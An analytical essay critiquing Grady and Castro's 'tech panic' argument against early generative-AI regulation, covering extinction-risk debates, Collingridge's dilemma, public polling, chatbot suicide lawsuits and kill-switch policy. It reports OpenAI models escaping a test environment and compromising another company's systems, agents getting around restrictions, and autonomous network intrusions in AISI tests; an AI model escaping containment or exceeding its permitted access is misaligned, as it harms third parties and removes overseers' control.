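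Grady and Castro say that books, records, films and generative AI share three traits: each has a range of functions, brings new types of content, and makes content cheaper to produce. All of this is true of a chatbot that writes poems. But a book does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas developers now give AI systems a goal and let them take many steps toward it on their own. Books, records and films are therefore a poor comparison for judging the fear of losing control of AI, because that fear is about systems acting on their own, which the three traits don't cover.

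Both sides addressed a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Malo Bourgon (2023), speaking for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky cofounded, said that general AI systems are different and that the playbook of the last fifty years won't work for them. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar replied for the Center that each breakthrough tends to bring claims that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control. Both statements can be true. People always say "this time is different", which is a reason to ask for evidence of a difference, and quite a lot has appeared since 2023.

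On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The maintainers of Lean's mathematics library certified it a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks, one of them with a second, independently written checker, and found no errors. Nobody had written this proof down before, so Claude can't have been parroting it. Grady and Castro were describing the ChatGPT of early 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models. But Grady and Castro used that description to tell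 lawmakers how seriously to take warnings about the future, and it was a poor guide for that purpose.

In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that bears more directly on danger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and along routes that the testers had not planted. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. The conditions favored the attackers because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Grady and Castro had counted cyberattacks among the real risks, but they hadn't allowed for an AI system that carries out the attack itself. The test is evidence that the models can break into a network when told to, but they may never try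 it otherwise.

### The best case for the record

In May 2023 there was little direct evidence about the risk of extinction from AI, and experts disagreed. A lawmaker who couldn't judge the technical arguments might still reasonably have started from how often past alarms had proved right, and adjusted from there.

Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in twenty about new technology is right. The odds against any new alarm are then 19 to 1. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would shorten those odds to 19 to 10, or roughly a one-in-three chance that the alarm is right. So the record of past alarms matters a lot at the start and less with each piece of direct evidence. Relying on it in 2023 was not foolish, but by the end of 2026 it should count for much less.

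How the record was compiled also matters. Alexander points out that an example tells us almost nothing if the person offering it looked only for examples on one side, and Grady and Castro offer only cases that ended well. Extinction warnings raise a further problem, because nobody would survive to record one that came true. Any living historian would find that every past extinction warning had failed, whether the risk had been large or small.

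### Other skeptics

Many people share Grady and Castro's view. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the extinction claims "nonsense with no basis in fact" and fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Some of his examples support this, such as a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964. But he also lists a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. This is a weak example of catastrophes "none of which ever occurred", since by his own figure Covid-19 killed seven million. Lewis thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever posed an existential threat, and then only in the many hundreds.

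Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, including Barkley of the Abundance Institute, list signs that panic has influenced a piece of writing. These include quasi-religious language, allusions to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of trade-offs. The list helps readers spot overheated prose, but a true warning could show all of these signs.

Other skeptics dismiss the risk of extinction but still want regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and inequality, and the linguist Emily Bender are more skeptical of the technology than Grady and Castro. They deny that language models understand anything or can reason, and the Riemann proof is at least as hard to reconcile with their account as with Grady and Castro's. But they want policy to address wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography,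 wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing. Paul Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, likewise calls the chief executives' talk of doom a "misdirection play" and asks Congress for rules. So disbelief in extinction doesn't by itself lead to regulatory caution. Suspicion of motives does little to settle whether to regulate either, since Grady and Castro think the critics spread fear to raise money, while Barrett thinks the companies do it to avoid oversight.

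### Castro in September 2026

Castro wrote about extinction again in a 16 September 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. Castro replied that there is "no empirical basis" for any such number, because we have no historical record to calculate it from and no model that turns today's capabilities into a probability.

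Castro is right that nobody measured the 10 percent, but a low estimate has no measurement behind it either, and he clearly thinks the risk is low. His reason is that extinction requires a long chain of events. AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain autonomy and resources. People must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome any remaining obstacles. A long chain does lower the odds, though perhaps by less than it seems. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if each of the five steps had a 60 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 8 percent, close to the figure he objects to.

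His historical comparisons have improved, because he now cites warnings of global catastrophe instead of fears about novels and jazz. One is "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the world. The other is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. But nobody has built the nanomachines, so the first warning remains untested. Physicists answered the second by pointing out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without harm, not by counting earlier scares, and so far there is no equivalent argument about AI.

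Castro's view of extinction itself has not changed much, but his view of what AI can do clearly has. As late as December 2025, a summary of one of his articles described AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". In May 2026, ITIF (2026) quoted him as saying that "the cyber threat is real" and that AI-powered defense is the only solution. His *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?* includes AI that might "go rogue" among risks that "deserve serious attention". In the September article, he accepts that researchers have demonstrated pieces of the chain, including AI agents that find ways around restrictions, though only "in controlled settings". That qualification was already doubtful because, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment during an internal security evaluation in July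 and compromised part of another company's systems.

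## The advice to postpone regulation

Under the heading "Don't Overreact", Grady and Castro tell policymakers to "hit pause on any new legislation or regulations directly targeting generative AI" until the last stage of the tech panic cycle, when people no longer believe the warnings. They say that any new laws that are necessary should address "actual harms, not imaginary ones".

Grady and Castro don't say whether a law against an actual harm may come during the pause or must wait until it ends. Their summary also gives an earlier end point for the pause, "until the hysteria dissipates", which in their own model would be the stage when fear is falling. With either end point, lawmakers would decide when to act based on the public mood, not on anything they have learned about the technology.

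The pause would not change existing law. Someone who defrauds people with a chatbot still commits fraud, and a company is still liable for a defective product. Lawmakers could presumably also pass new laws on fraud or hiring, as long as these applied to every tool and not only to generative AI.

Grady and Castro praise Britain for "treading lightly", because it accepted in its proposed framework that legislation on generative AI would be premature. They criticize members of the European Parliament for adding generative AI to the AI Act at the last minute, although the technology had existed for nearly a decade. They also object, in a single sentence, that China's government had proposed rules specific to generative AI, but they don't describe those rules.

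### Rules for a technology or for its uses

"Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution" has a sensible reason for objecting to the EU amendments, which classed text generators as high-risk whatever their use. A chatbot that screens job applicants can do very different kinds of damage from one that writes bedtime stories, even if both run on the same model. A rule for the model burdens both. It also misses an employer who uses a simpler program to reject applicants unfairly, while a rule about hiring would cover that employer too.

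In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and two co-authors (2025) make a case for treating generative AI separately. Regulators designed many of their tools for predictive AI, which does one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. They can test such a system against known outcomes. A generative model has no single task, so testing it reveals little about how it will behave after another company has adapted it. Generative AI also raises new legal concerns, and responsibility for the finished product is spread along a chain of companies.

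Wang and Barocas still recommend regulating uses and impacts. They argue that a rule covering every generative model can be based on little except technical properties such as size and computing power, which are poor guides to harm. They agree with Grady and Castro about what to regulate, but they don't advise waiting for the public to calm down.

Experience with computing thresholds supports the report's advice to postpone regulation. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which they define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed that line when the US government first used it in 2023. The paper cites a forecast that about 30 notable models will be above the line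 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Some dangers come from the model itself, though. A law about how customers use AI would not have covered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, because no customer was involved.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Postponing regulation makes sense if laws written in a panic are poor, if waiting does little harm, and if lawmakers can tell when the panic has ended. Grady and Castro argue only for the first of these, and briefly, although the film censorship they describe is decent evidence for it. They mostly take the other two for granted.

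The classic difficulty with waiting is David Collingridge's dilemma of control, on which Orben also draws. Controlling a technology late is slow and expensive, but controlling it early is hard to justify because "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, late control is hard partly because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have by then grown up around it.

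This dilemma partly supports Grady and Castro, since lawmakers in May 2023 knew little about what generative AI would do, but it also poses a serious problem for their timetable. They define the end of the panic partly as the point when society has integrated the technology, so they would have lawmakers begin at about the time when, on Collingridge's account, changing course is hardest. Generative AI has already moved some way toward that point. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

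How much it matters if regulation is postponed depends on the harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least, and may not work at all later. This is a good argument for acting early against harms that spread fast and are hard to reverse, but a much weaker one for regulating problems such as poorly written chatbot essays.

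Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and he did not conclude that governments should ban whatever they don't understand. Genus and Stirling list some of his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, making decisions that people can correct, and not depending on a few very large units. A law that expires unless lawmakers renew it would fit this approach. So would a law that only requires companies to report accidents, which would also give lawmakers some of the knowledge they lack early on. Grady and Castro don't discuss such options.

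Following this advice requires someone to decide when the panic is over. The model has no measure of fear, so a legislator who wants a law can say the panic has ended, a company that dislikes the law can say it is still going on, and whoever wins that argument decides when regulation may begin. A technology that did the feared damage could never reach the model's last stage, so the advice, taken literally, would delay regulation longest in the cases where the warnings were right. The exception for actual harms solves this only if it applies during the pause.

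### Restraint without a panic

The best reply to these objections is *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska. Dickinson also describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate, but his main arguments do not depend on there being a panic.

He thinks that general law, which courts apply case by case, already covers most of what AI can do wrong. For example, ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can apply to this seemingly new problem because it has never required a human author. Someone who publishes a damaging falsehood is liable if they were at fault, and a careless design can be the fault. Self-driving cars are harder, because sometimes nobody can trace a crash to a particular mistake. Even then, courts could make the manufacturer prove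 that it took care, or hold it liable without proof of fault.

Special laws have drawbacks that their supporters tend to overlook. Lawmakers can't gather the knowledge they would need, because it is scattered among millions of users and firms. They turn to the largest companies for help, and those companies favor rules that they can meet but smaller rivals can't. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

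Laws are also hard to change. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers, and ten years later extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Employers and prosecutors began using it against people who had only broken a workplace computer policy. The Supreme Court ended this only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license plate database for personal reasons.

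This is a substantive reply to Collingridge, because an early law can become as entrenched as an early technology. It also means nobody has to declare the panic over, since Dickinson would prefer general law in calm times too.

His examples support his argument less than he suggests. He wants to rely on courts, but lower courts disagreed about the computer fraud law for decades. He makes fun of old elevator laws, including a Minnesota statute that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But he mentions in a footnote that other statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, and he doesn't consider how much those statutes contributed to the elevator's good safety record.

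Dickinson concedes that new technology "very often" calls for some legal innovation, though usually just to clarify how existing law applies. By default, he wants legal remedies to come "after the harm, not before the idea". This works when a court can make the company pay for the harm, but some harms would be too large for any company to pay for, and no one could bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

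### Has the fear faded?

If familiarity calms people, Americans might have begun to worry less about AI by now. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table combines the answers in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) with usage figures from its *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026).

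| Percent of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| More concerned than excited, ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| More concerned than excited, ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Have used ChatGPT, all adults | – | – | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| Have used ChatGPT, ages 18–29 | – | – | 33 | 43 | 58 | 61 |
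| Have used ChatGPT, ages 50–64 | – | – | 13 | 17 | 25 | 37 |

The survey dates in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) show that the big jump in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but the 2021 and 2022 figures are nearly the same. Grady and Castro published during the jump, so they were right that concern was rising. Since then, overall concern has hardly changed, while the share of adults who have used ChatGPT has more than doubled.

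Overall concern has stayed flat, but the trends differ by age. Concern has risen along with use among adults under 30, who use ChatGPT most. Among those aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen by 12 points since 2023 while use has nearly tripled, as Grady and Castro would predict. Neither trend proves that using ChatGPT changes how people feel about AI. Young people may simply be worried about finding work, as 73 percent of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier.

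Other polls found similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 percent thought it was developing too quickly in February, when about half of adults were using chatbots. These polls show that the public is still concerned about AI, but not that people are panicking, since someone can be more concerned than excited for good reasons.

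One reading is that familiarity has not reduced fear of AI, at least not overall. The other is that three years is too short a test. In the report's cases the cycle takes decades. Edison's phonograph came 65 years before the musicians' recording ban of 1942, after which, Grady and Castro say, fears deflated. This second reading fits the report's model but undermines its advice to postpone regulation. Waiting 65 years from ChatGPT's release would put off any law on generative AI until 2087. Grady and Castro can't have meant a delay that long, since they wanted regulation "temporarily on hold".

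### A suicide and a chatbot

One example in the report bears directly on the harm that waiting can do. In 2023 *The Brussels Times* reported that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Grady and Castro objected that the story was "dangerously implying a causal link", and said that it repeated claims from the 19th-century mania about novels. They were right to be careful about the cause, because a single death after a conversation can't establish one. But by grouping the story with old panics, they dismissed a report that should have been investigated.

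Many similar claims have since reached the courts. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated lawsuits at 33 by December. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company on a single day that October, alleging a variety of illegal activities (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't show how many deaths, if any, a chatbot helped to cause.

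OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is more than a million people. Any product with so many users will have many who are in despair, so the figure isn't evidence that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. But at that scale, even a small change in how it responds could matter a great deal.

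The comparison with novels also fails here because a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to what each person types, and the company can change how it responds. Chatbots usually leave a transcript too, so a court may learn much more about these deaths than anyone could about those that newspapers blamed on novels in the 1880s.

Lawmakers have acted before the courts have settled whether chatbots have caused suicides. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. New York has a similar law. Such a rule can be sensible even if no chatbot has ever caused a suicide, because the company can direct a user in danger to help. But the rule directly targets a kind of generative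 AI, so following the 2023 advice would have delayed it unless the exception for actual harms applied.

The lawsuits give Dickinson some support, because families have been able to sue for negligence without waiting for a new statute. But KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible. So nobody can say how much harm postponing regulation has done, or assume that it was small.

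### What governments did

Governments mostly didn't wait. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The EU adopted its AI Act the following year, which includes duties for general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are narrower and deal with catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

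Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Members of both parties had drafted one in the House, and two other members had introduced a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. A similar bill failed in the Senate in September. Even without such a law, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models in 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*. The Center's complaint that this happened without warning is fair, and it is also a reason to have rules in advance.

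The same article opposes mandatory kill switches. It argues that hackers would try to seize control of them, and that a developer may be unable to shut down a model that other people run on their own machines. It also points out that stopping OpenAI's agents in July would not have secured the systems they had already entered. These practical objections to a particular rule don't depend on whether anyone is panicking.

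In November, Castro set out an agenda for Congress in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. He still opposes pauses in AI development and sweeping restrictions, and he wants faster adoption of AI in health care, education and transportation. But he supports "sensible safeguards", more federal money for safety research, and a federal center for AI standards.

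The Center's larger change is on rules aimed at the technology itself. In August it asked Congress to have federal experts define frontier models by what they can do, so that frontier laws would cover only the few models whose capabilities "warrant exceptional regulation". In 2023, Grady and Castro had opposed any new rule directly targeting generative AI until the panic was over. The Center has not said that the panic has ended, and by Pew's measure Americans are as concerned as they were in the summer of 2023.
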